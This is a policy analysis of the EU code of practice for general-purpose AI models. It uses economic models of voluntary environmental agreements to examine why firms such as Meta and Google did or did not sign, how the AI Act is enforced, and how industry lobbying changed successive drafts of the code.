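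The difficulty is getting the first firms to sign. Brau and Carraro recommended a minimum participation rule, under which the agreement takes effect only if a set number of firms join. They cited a survey in which all but two of 122 international environmental agreements had such a rule, but they knew of no equivalent in agreements with firms. Dawson and Segerson's target has a similar effect, since the agreement collapses if too few firms take part. Brau and Carraro found that, when signatories keep some of the benefits, a strict enough target can bring in every firm, while a less strict one may leave some out.

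They also recommended keeping an agreement open to any firm that wants to join. Signing can give firms a cost advantage over their competitors, so existing signatories may prefer to keep others out. They suggested requiring a minimum effort from each signatory to prevent what they called "cosmetic agreements". In their model, this requirement can even raise profits, because each firm's effort also lowers the other signatories' costs and firms left to themselves make too little effort.

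Governments have differed in how much they reward signatories. Denmark and the United Kingdom gave them large discounts on energy or carbon taxes. According to Innes and Sam (2008), one US programme promised that firms would get no special scrutiny for staying out and no relief for joining. The later Performance Track programme offered members less frequent reporting and faster reviews of some permits.

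The EU code is closer to Performance Track. The Commission has promised easier treatment only to signatories, as Brau and Carraro recommended. The code is also open to new signatories, but it took effect without a minimum number of signatures, so a firm couldn't make its signature conditional on its competitors signing.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists make a similar argument about the "shadow of hierarchy", the possibility that a government will step in if an industry doesn't regulate itself. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied industry self-regulation in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. But once the firms had headed off the legislation, they carried out their commitments under only a weak threat. The two sectors studied performed differently,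 which Héritier and Eckert attributed to differences in market incentives.

This finding is a problem for Dawson and Segerson's model, which assumes that the tax takes effect immediately if firms miss the target. A government that has put a bill aside may need years to revive it, and firms know this. Segerson and Wu (2005) dealt with the problem in *Nonpoint pollution control*, which models farmers who pollute a lake or river. If the threat of a tax disappears after farmers meet the target once, and they can easily undo the measures they took, they stop cutting pollution in the next period. Segerson and Wu therefore assumed that the regulator repeats the threat in every period.

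High participation may weaken the threat of legislation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms made all three groups of people tested less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A code that some firms refuse to sign may therefore leave more political support for a law than one that every firm signs.

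Lawmakers passed the AI Act before the EU code existed, so signing the code can't prevent a law that is already in force. Firms can still hope that the Commission will enforce the act mildly or that lawmakers will amend it, as they did with the AI Omnibus. Either would weaken the legal threat behind the code.

### When the law binds each firm separately

In Dawson and Segerson's model, the regulator taxes every firm if the industry misses its target and no firm if the industry meets it. Dawson and Segerson deliberately left out policies that tax only the firms that don't join. The AI Act uses neither approach. Meta, which refused to sign the code, has the same duties for a given kind of model as Google, which signed.

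Suppose that in the two-firm example the law limits each firm to 8 units of emissions instead of threatening a tax. A firm that obeys now earns $96 whether or not it or its rival signs an agreement. It can earn $100 only by breaking the law. Neither firm has to cut its emissions to 6 units to make up for the other, so the extra cost of free-riding also disappears.

Firms would then have a different reason to sign. In Dawson and Segerson's model, a firm joins because the agreement would collapse without it. No firm has that reason to sign the EU code, because the act's duties stay the same however many firms sign, so the model's proof that enough firms will join doesn't apply. A provider signs if the code is a cheaper or safer way to meet duties it already has. It is therefore more useful to ask, as Brau and Carraro do, what signatories get that others don't.

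The closest thing to a collective threat was the Commission's power to write common rules if the code failed. But that power didn't depend on the number of signatures, so it gave individual firms little reason to sign.

Firms can still save money by staying out if the code requires more than the law. Suppose the law limits emissions to 8 units but the code limits them to 7. A signatory earns $91, or $5 less than a firm that only obeys the law. Signing is worthwhile only if it saves the firm more than $5 in other ways, such as less paperwork, fewer inspections or a lower risk of fines.

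It isn't always clear how much the EU code adds to the act. For example, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the code requires signatories to have independent outside experts evaluate their models if they can find qualified ones. Article 55 of the act requires evaluations but doesn't say that outsiders must do them, so a firm that hasn't signed could argue that its own tests are enough. The act leaves room for such arguments partly because lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in the process and left the rules for it "relatively underspecified", as Gardhouse and colleagues put it.

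Firms that don't sign can also use the methods the code describes. The law doesn't stop this kind of free-riding, which is less serious if the firms still do what the act requires.

Pollution also differs from AI risk in that one firm can make up for another's emissions by cutting its own further, which is why Dawson and Segerson's target can be met despite free-riding. An AI developer can't make a competitor's model safer by testing its own more. Partial participation in the EU code is therefore enough only if the Commission can make the firms that stay out meet the act's requirements.

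### What enforcement has to achieve

A firm that ignores the limit of 8 units in the example saves $4. A $40 fine deters the firm only if it believes there is at least a 10% chance that it will have to pay. For a $20 fine, the chance has to be at least 20%. In general, the expected fine has to be at least as large as the saving.

The AI Act allows large fines, but a high maximum may not be enough to deter violations. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, the 3% limit would be €3 billion. A 5% chance of paying it means an expected fine of €150 million, and a developer might lose more than that by delaying a major model for extra safety tests. The Commission can also order other measures, and a finding against a company could harm its reputation. But the Commission would probably rarely impose the maximum fine, so the chance of being caught matters more.

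The AI Office also needs much more information than the regulator in Dawson and Segerson's pollution model, which can measure total emissions without checking each firm. The AI Office has to find out what each developer has done about each model, and it starts with less information about the firms that haven't signed. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that all penalties come from the act, not the code. The Commission therefore has to show that a firm's own measures fall short of the act, which takes technical staff and time. Gardhouse and colleagues note that both self-regulation and public enforcement under the act depend on available resources.

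Penalties work better when they also cover the past. In Segerson and Wu's model, a tax that applies only to future pollution can leave some farmers free-riding or the whole group missing the target. If the regulator can also tax pollution from the period in which the farmers missed the target, it can design the tax so that waiting saves a farmer nothing and the only stable result is everyone doing their share at the lowest total cost.

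Fines under the AI Act can have a similar effect because the Commission considers past conduct and how long an infringement lasted. But in the year before the Commission could fine providers, firms outside the code had less reason to worry about failing to comply with the act.

The Commission also has to check the firms that did sign. Brau and Carraro call a firm a free-rider if it joins an agreement without improving its performance. They point to a US climate programme for electric utilities in which some firms achieved substantial results while others cooperated only symbolically. The AI companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, with no law behind them, also varied in how well they carried them out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave the companies scores ranging from 13.3% to 83.3%.

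The AI Act should work better than a pledge with no law behind it, but only if the Commission checks what signatories do. If it kept assuming their good faith long after they signed, while questioning firms that had not signed, a firm that wanted to do as little as possible would have a good reason to sign.

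## The case for staying out

Meta, xAI and the US government objected to the EU code, and Google signed it despite similar complaints. The companies' public statements are short, so checking their claims mostly means comparing the code with the AI Act.

### What the companies said

On 4 February 2025, when the code was in its second draft, Meta's head of global policy, Joel Kaplan, said the rules went beyond the act and were "frankly, unworkable". He said Meta wouldn't sign "the current draft" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). Eight digital industry groups had told the Commission in January that the code would add requirements the act didn't contain.

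The day after the final text came out in July, Meta and Google both said they would study it before deciding whether to sign (Stieffatre, *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*). On 18 July Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). His post didn't name any provision of the code, but it cited a letter in which some 40 large companies had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the new rules. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) recounts that Meta shared the companies' concern that over-reach would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European firms building on them.

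xAI announced on 31 July that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly an over-reach", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025).

Google and Meta publicly criticised the draft in February, as Nover notes in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final version was closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early text. But it still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

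A reluctant signatory and an abstainer may have similar views of a code. Suppose signing would save each of two firms 10 units in paperwork and delay. If the extra measures cost one firm 9 units and the other 11, both will complain, but only the first will sign. After the final text was published, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said that signatories were still "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". Amazon and Google signed within weeks, so they presumably thought the disadvantage was small or that the benefits outweighed it.

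### Where the code goes beyond the act

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper on the second draft, was more specific than Kaplan. It objected to compulsory outside risk assessments, public reports every six months, and detailed disclosure of a model's size, training data and energy use. It also said the drafters were reviving ideas that lawmakers had debated and rejected. Comparing the final code with the act on these and related points gives mixed results.

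| Subject | AI Act | Final EU code | Does the code add to the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Requires evaluations but doesn't say that outsiders must do them | Requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yes |
| Public safety information | Requires reports to authorities, not to the public | Requires published summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Yes, in some cases |
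| Complaints from rightsholders | Doesn't mention a complaints contact | Requires a named contact | Yes, a little |
| Copyright in a model's output | Requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Requires safeguards against reproducing protected works | Disputed |
| Model size and energy use | Lists both in an annex on documentation | Includes both in the Model Documentation Form | No |
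| Summary of training content | Requires one, using a Commission template | Leaves this to the act and the template | No |

Kaplan was therefore right that some measures go beyond the act, though "far beyond" is harder to justify. The clearest additions are in the safety chapter, the only chapter xAI accepted, so for xAI at least, having to do more than the act requires was not enough reason to refuse.

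Lawmakers also expected that a code might ask for more than the act does. Article 56 says codes should cover "at least" the duties in the act, and signing is voluntary. The additions become a bigger problem if the AI Office judges every firm by them, including those that didn't sign. A developer that did all its testing in-house would then have to defend a choice the act seems to allow.

Some complaints about the code are really about requirements in the act, which apply even to developers that don't sign the code. Those developers must still provide a training summary, and they must document their model's size and energy use unless they qualify for the open-source exemption. xAI's statement, for example, criticised the act and the code together.

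Copyright is the hardest point to settle. CCIA Europe said the final copyright chapter had "worsened" and contained measures outside the act's remit. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the code's "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act". Safeguards against infringing output could reasonably be part of the copyright policy that Article 53 requires, but until a court rules on this, a developer could also argue that the article is about how it trains its models.

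### Legal uncertainty and the cost of staying out

Meta had some grounds for saying the code left developers unsure of their position. Lawyers quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said the copyright chapter fell short of businesses' hopes because it didn't explain what providers must disclose about copyright material used in training. But the duty to disclose comes from the act, so a firm that stays out faces the same uncertainty. It also has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are adequate, without an approved text to rely on. Giulio Uras, a lawyer quoted by Jackson, said that making the code voluntary delayed legal certainty and encouraged firms to comply in different ways.

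A firm might still prefer a vague duty to a precise promise. A precise promise makes it clearer what the firm must do, but it also makes a failure easier to catch. The act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines, including an initial report within two days if a model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A signatory that reports such a disruption after four days has broken its commitment, while a firm that hasn't signed can argue that four days was not an undue delay.

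There appears to be no public estimate of what it costs to comply by alternative means. A firm of any size would have to do much of the work, such as comparing its measures with the code, so Meta should be able to afford it more easily than a start-up. If the AI Office rejects a firm's explanation, the resulting delay or fine could be a greater burden than the work itself.

Staying out at first was also fairly low-risk because the Commission couldn't fine providers until August 2026. A firm could wait to see how the AI Office treated signatories and then join. Leaving after signing would attract more attention than joining late. Waiting made sense even for a firm that had no strong objection to the text, although Meta never described its refusal as waiting.

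### Smaller and open-weight developers

Large firms can benefit from rules that cost them money. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", a term from a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. Suppose a code costs every developer €6 million a year. Before this cost, one large developer earns €100 million a year and three small ones earn €5 million each. The small firms would each lose €1 million by complying, so they leave the market. If all their customers move to the large firm and are equally profitable there, it gains €15 million and pays €6 million, which leaves it €9 million better off. With only one small rival, it would gain €5 million but still pay €6 million, which would leave it €1 million worse off.

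This gives small firms a reason to distrust a code that large competitors helped to shape. They can refuse to sign, but that won't protect them if customers start to expect a signature. *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* (Gross, 2025) quotes Vivien Peaden, a technology lawyer, who predicted that once most of the main AI providers followed the code, the others would too.

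The evidence that firms have used the EU code to burden their competitors is weak. Most small firms can leave out the safety chapter, the most expensive of the code's three chapters. Several little-known companies signed at the start and remain signatories. Google and Meta also spent months asking for lighter rules, which would be an unlikely way to burden competitors. They could still have defended particular rules that hurt rivals more, and there appears to be no study of the code's effect on competition.

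Developers of open models had a more specific objection. The first draft included a measure on copyright infringement by systems that others build on a model. According to Communia (2024), which campaigns for wider access to knowledge and culture, AI providers and civil society groups argued at a drafting meeting that the measure went beyond Article 53. They also said that open-source projects often lack a stable group of maintainers who could carry out such duties over the long term. The measure exempted small and medium-sized companies, but not larger developers of open models.

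This is a practical problem as well as a legal one. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter the output or close a customer's account. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), its developer has much less control. The final code partly allows for this by letting developers of models with a free and open-source licence warn users in the documentation against infringing uses, instead of prohibiting those uses in their terms of use. These developers must still build suitable safeguards into the model.

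Jeff Le, a policy consultant quoted by Gross, thought copyright worried Meta because open models were a big part of its plan to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. That is plausible, but Le is an outsider, and Kaplan's July post didn't mention copyright. A company that releases open models can also still sign. Mistral AI has released many of its models openly, and it signed even though it had asked the EU to delay the AI Act for two years, a request reported in The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

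Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also release open models, but none of them appears to have publicly explained why it hasn't signed. They may have objected to the code, seen little benefit in it or never seriously considered it. Their absence gives some support to Kaplan's complaint about "Western" open models, because the code's extra measures bind only the firms that sign. But the act itself applies to Chinese developers that place models on the EU market, just as it applies to Meta.

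### Was Meta's refusal a political signal?

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that Meta's early refusal had little to do with the code's content. The timing gives some support to this view. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would work with President Trump to push back against countries trying to rein in social media platforms. A few weeks later, Kaplan criticised the code in an interview where he also complained about Europe's treatment of US technology companies.

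But in February Kaplan rejected only the draft as it then stood. He didn't rule out signing a later version, and Meta said in July that it wanted to study the final one. Nemitz and Oueslati therefore read too much into the February statement. Meta's complaints about uncertainty also predate Trump's second term. As Jackson notes, it criticised European AI regulation in a 2024 letter with Spotify, SAP, Ericsson and other companies.

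The US government raised its own objections in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the code as drafted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The letter called the code too burdensome and asked the EU to pause the AI Act's introduction until it had dealt with US objections, according to the news site PYMNTS. The US also offered to send technical experts. Asking for a pause went further than refusing to sign a voluntary code, because a pause would have relieved every developer of legal duties. Those duties began on schedule in August.

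Washington's opposition didn't keep most large US developers out of the code. In May, an AI Office official said US companies didn't seem to have changed their attitude to it since Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official had an interest in saying so, but the signatures in August were consistent with that claim. If Meta wanted to please the US government, it gave that aim more weight than its competitors did.

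Meta also kept asking for changes after refusing to sign the code. In September 2025 its German subsidiary registered a request to have the code and the Commission's guidelines and transparency templates revised and harmonised. The entry, Facebook Germany's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* ("Changes to the EU regulatory framework for AI", 2025), was still current in June 2026. A company that had refused only to make a political point would have less reason to keep lobbying over the details. But lobbying is cheap for a firm of Meta's size, and it can have both political and practical motives.

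### Meta's record with other voluntary schemes

Meta's decisions on other AI schemes offer a further check on its motives.

| Date | Scheme | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Biden White House commitments on AI safety | Joined |
| July 2025 | EU code for general-purpose AI | Refused |
| June 2026 | US government reviews of AI models | Had not agreed, but said it hoped to |
| July 2026 | EU code on labelling AI-generated content | Signed |
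| September 2026 | Trump White House commitments on AI | Signed |

Meta was one of seven US companies in the 2023 scheme, a set of safety commitments for AI products before release (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, 2023). Three years later, it was reportedly the only major US developer that had not agreed to share its models with the federal government for voluntary review. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on tests, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May 2026 to give it early access to new models.

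Meta told Reuters that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon (*US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, 2026), though some coverage called the company a holdout. Stanciuc notes in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) that the account of government pressure came from a New York Times report, not an official disclosure. That account shows that Meta was slower than its competitors, which is weaker evidence than an outright refusal. Meta staff were due to discuss voluntary safety testing with Trump's advisers in August, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026).

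In September Meta signed the White House commitments, which include internal safety teams and outside auditors. Signing doesn't necessarily mean Meta had come to accept the kind of testing the EU code requires. The White House completed a separate framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the next month. Without the text, outsiders couldn't compare its terms with the EU code's safety chapter.

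The labelling code is the most useful comparison because it comes under the same AI Act as the general-purpose code. The European Commission promised signatories of both codes much the same benefits. Meta signed the labelling code a year after declining to sign the general-purpose code, so it can't have an objection in principle to signing EU codes or to showing compliance this way.

The content of the labelling code may explain the difference. Reinisch (2026) writes in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta had been working on labels for AI-generated content since February 2024. Signing probably required less change than the general-purpose code would have, though Reinisch still warned against confusing users with too many labels and adding regulatory complexity. Meta's record is consistent with a company signing codes that are close to its existing practice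 and refusing those that require much more.

Meta was also slow to join the reviews that the Trump administration was asking for, which counts against the idea that it simply does what Washington wants. But political considerations could still have affected its refusal to sign the EU code in 2025. When it signed the labelling code a year later, the Commission was about to gain its power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and concern about AI security had grown in Washington. These decisions are too few, and differ in too many ways, to separate the effect of Meta's objections to the EU code's content from that of its political interests.

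## Did the search for signatures change the text of the EU code?

Between December 2024 and July 2025, the experts drafting the EU code dropped or softened several measures that Google and other developers opposed. They took illegal discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, removed a duty to check the copyright status of data obtained from others, and made the publication of safety reports conditional. But they kept independent outside evaluation, which Google opposed just as openly. Industry objections clearly changed the code. It is harder to show that the drafters gave way because they feared losing signatures, as some critics believe.

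### Four provisions in four versions

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues explained many of their changes to the code in notes inside the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
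| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Mandatory risk | Optional risk | Not among the four mandatory risks |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required, with little detail | Required if the firm can't show that its model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required for every identified risk, unless a comparable model is already on the market | Required, with similar exceptions |
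| Copyright checks on third-party data | Due diligence | Due diligence, with assurances and samples | Reasonable efforts to find out how the data was collected | No separate measure |
| Publication of safety documents | Reports on each model | Reports or similar documents, with some information removed | Only where necessary to assess and reduce systemic risk | Summaries, on the same condition |

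The second draft of the code added new obligations to the first, as Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but most of the softening came in the third.

### Discrimination and fundamental rights

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and DLA Piper (2024) give the same list. The second draft merged automated research into loss of human oversight, which left five. It kept discrimination and gave the example of automated decision systems that could treat large numbers of people illegally.

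The second draft also had a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", including surveillance, privacy violations and child sexual abuse material. Signatories had to consider these when they looked for further systemic risks, but they didn't have to treat them as systemic. The drafters published this ranking in December 2024, before Meta announced that it wouldn't sign.

The third draft moved discrimination from the mandatory list of risks to the lower tier. Signatories then had to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The draft also required signatories to define an unacceptable level of risk only for risks on the mandatory list, so they no longer had to decide in advance how much discrimination would be too much.

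The final code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, and discrimination isn't one of them. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each firm judges whether its own model poses them.

The drafters justified the change by saying that these risks were "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act and by other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing laws don't cover the risks that come from the models themselves.

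Both sides can cite the act's definition of systemic risk. It mentions fundamental rights, which supports the critics. But it also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which supports the other side because much simpler software can discriminate too. CDT answered this point with research showing that larger models had more prejudice against speakers of an American dialect, even though they processed the dialect better.

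### Outside evaluation

After the first draft, some participants wanted stricter rules on outside evaluation and others wanted it to be voluntary. Providers told the drafters that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the measure could become, in effect, an approval procedure. In the second draft, the drafters limited the requirement for outside assessors to providers that couldn't show that their model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or that lacked the expertise to do the assessment themselves. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody suitable could rely on its own staff and explain why.

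The third draft made outside assessment the default for every systemic risk the provider had identified. The main exception was for a model at least as safe as one already on the market. To qualify, the provider had to meet several conditions, such as its model scoring no higher than the existing one on tests of dangerous capabilities. A provider that found no assessor had to count this as extra uncertainty when it decided whether the risk was acceptable.

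Providers got some concessions in return. The duty wouldn't start until 2 November 2025, and firms could turn down assessors who refused to protect trade secrets. The drafters also replaced a separate requirement for "non-restrictive access" after release with access through an API, which lets outside software use the model. But they added free access for researchers, including to versions without some of the safeguards, and cut the usual maximum wait before researchers could publish their findings from 60 days to 30.

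Overall, the third draft was at least as demanding as the second and harder to evade. The final code kept the requirement and the exceptions for comparable models and failed searches.

### Copyright and data from others

The copyright check on third-party data lost the most of the four provisions. Under the second draft, a signatory acquiring a private dataset would ask for assurances about the copyright status of its contents and check whether those assurances were plausible. If they weren't good enough, the signatory would study the dataset's description and a random sample.

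The third draft required much less. A signatory that used third-party data without the rightsholders' permission had to make "reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers that collected it had obeyed websites' robots.txt files. Checking the supplier's website might be enough. The final code dropped this measure. It has five copyright measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, down from six in the third draft.

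If a developer downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books, checking a random sample would probably reveal the piracy, but asking about robots.txt might not. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the campaign group Open Future, which warned that the third draft would leave such downloads outside the code. Copyright law still applies to these downloads, but signatories no longer promise to check them.

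The drafts only partly support Corporate Europe Observatory's description of a general shift from duties to "reasonable efforts". The second draft already asked for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" on third-party data, and the change was in how much those efforts had to achieve. The third draft kept the ban on using models to infringe copyright, except for models with a free and open-source licence, although the group writes that the ban became a promise of reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. That promise instead replaced one of "best efforts" to stop models from memorising works too closely.

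Other changes fit the description better. For example, the second draft committed signatories to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, but the third only encouraged them to.

The final code was stricter than the third draft about what models output. It requires safeguards against reproducing protected works, whereas the third draft asked for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of repeated infringement. Copyright holders therefore lost one protection in the final round and gained another. Many of them had been unhappy with the second draft as well. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German authors' rights group, complained in its statement *Intellectual property for all* that the draft didn't reflect rightsholders' interests.

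### Publishing safety information

Providers objected to publishing a report on every model with systemic risk, saying it was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The second draft allowed them to remove sensitive commercial information if publishing it would bring society little benefit. Providers could also publish a model card, a shorter document that many developers already release with a new model. They still had to publish something about each model, as well as the framework they used to manage its risks.

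The third draft required publication only "where necessary to effectively enable" the assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and the final code has a similar condition. A signatory can therefore argue that publication is unnecessary and share its documents only with the AI Office. This most affects outside researchers, who can't check unpublished reports.

### Who had access to the drafters?

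Model providers had their own meetings with the experts who wrote the code. When it published the third draft, the European Commission (2025) publicly offered "dedicated workshops" to providers and to representatives of member states. All participants could join the working-group discussions, and the experts planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, investigated the workshops held for AI providers during the drafting of the code. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the providers on the reported invitation list, which suggests that a little over 30 providers were invited. The rest of the nearly 400 organisations in the process couldn't attend these workshops and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes they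 had been promised.

In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said the organisations were told there that only minor changes were still possible.

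In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers were indeed fewer than one in ten of the organisations, but a small group with separate meetings can have more influence than a large one that votes on questions.

There was also a reasonable case for meeting providers separately, because they would have to carry out the commitments. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all.

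The groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud. Accenture, a partner of several model providers, had bought the second firm, Intellera. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had large technology companies among its paying members. The consultants organised meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

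Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions. There is no public evidence that the consultants changed the meaning of any comment.

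The late access described by Nemitz and Oueslati could have mattered more. General comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the next public version was the final one in July. If a few US companies saw a newer text in between, other participants had no chance to answer those companies' objections. Outsiders also can't tell whether changes made after March, such as the removal of the measure on third-party data, came before or after those companies saw the text.

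### What the lobbying papers show

The two groups published their investigation on 30 April 2025, as Kroet reported. They relied on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change.

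Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions. They may have done so directly or taken the wording from a trade association. Either way, the identical text is good evidence of organised lobbying but weaker evidence that the lobbying worked, because the drafters could have made the change for the legal reason they gave. The Commission and the AI Office didn't respond to the groups before publication. The investigation also concentrates on measures that got weaker and gives little attention to those that survived.

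Public records support part of its account. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, lists six papers that the company sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. One 102-page paper went to the economics ministry on 15 January, the deadline for comments on the second draft. National governments were worth lobbying because they had seats on the AI Board.

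The register also shows that Google sent the finance ministry *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which accused the drafters of reviving ideas lawmakers had rejected. A one-page version for members of parliament, *AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), complained of compulsory outside assessments at every step of a model's development. This was an exaggeration, since the second draft required them before release only in the two cases described above.

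Lawmakers pushed in the opposite direction, but discrimination didn't return to the mandatory list. In March 2025, eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, expressing "great concern" about the weaker treatment of fundamental rights. Fortune (2025) reported that people who had helped to shape the AI Act feared the EU would water down its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. Their view is some evidence against the claim that the drafters were only bringing the code into line with the act, though it wouldn't bind a court.

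### Did Google get what it asked for?

Google is the most useful company to follow because it suggested it might not participate, left a record of its demands, and eventually signed. Most of its objections had some effect.

| What Google opposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Discrimination as a mandatory risk | Became optional in the third draft |
| Copyright checks on third-party data | Narrowed in the third draft, then removed |
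| Extensive public reporting | Became conditional in the third draft |
| Performance indicators for each measure | Removed in the third draft |
| Compulsory outside assessment | Stayed, with more detail |
| Disclosure of energy use | Stayed, reportedly with an exemption for missing data |

The drafters had to keep the energy requirement in some form because it comes from the act. The outside assessment measure doesn't come from the act, so it would have been an obvious one to drop if the drafters had been willing to give up anything for Google's signature. Google signed even though they kept it.

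But companies may have cared more about some measures than others. A source who worked on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The drafters gave up more on third-party data, where opposition was strongest, than on outside evaluation. This is consistent with trying to keep firms willing to sign, but the drafters might have responded the same way to strong technical or legal objections.

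Commitments that companies didn't contest offer a comparison. According to the second draft, respondents liked the commitment to report serious incidents, and the final code made it stricter by adding deadlines. Whistleblower protections, however, became weaker. The second draft required firms with more than 50 employees to have reporting channels and protections for staff. The third draft kept only a promise not to retaliate and a duty to tell workers about any AI Office mailbox for reports. Google's short papers don't mention whistleblowers, and EU law already requires many of these protections, so the drafters may have wanted to avoid repetition.

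### Other explanations for the changes

Some of the changes probably corrected legal overreach. The act doesn't require public safety reports, for example. Companies weren't alone in questioning the code's legal basis. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argued in April that the code threatened to undermine the act.

Legal correction doesn't explain all the changes, however. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that the final code excuses providers who lack energy data, although the act requires disclosure. He argued that this makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Ombudswoman then asked the Commission for more clarity (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission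 for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If Lagodinsky is right, the code requires less disclosure of energy data than the act.

Other edits look like ordinary technical improvements. In the second draft, the drafters asked firms to forecast when their models would reach each level of risk. In the third, they asked for forecasts of dangerous capabilities instead, because participants had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The drafters also stopped requiring firms to measure risk on a common scale. This makes signatories harder to compare, but the requirement did conflict with letting each firm define its own levels.

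The timing of some changes to the code is consistent with pressure from the US government. Vice President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the third draft came out a month later. The US letter opposing the code became public only in late April, so it can't easily explain the changes in that draft, but it could have influenced the final text.

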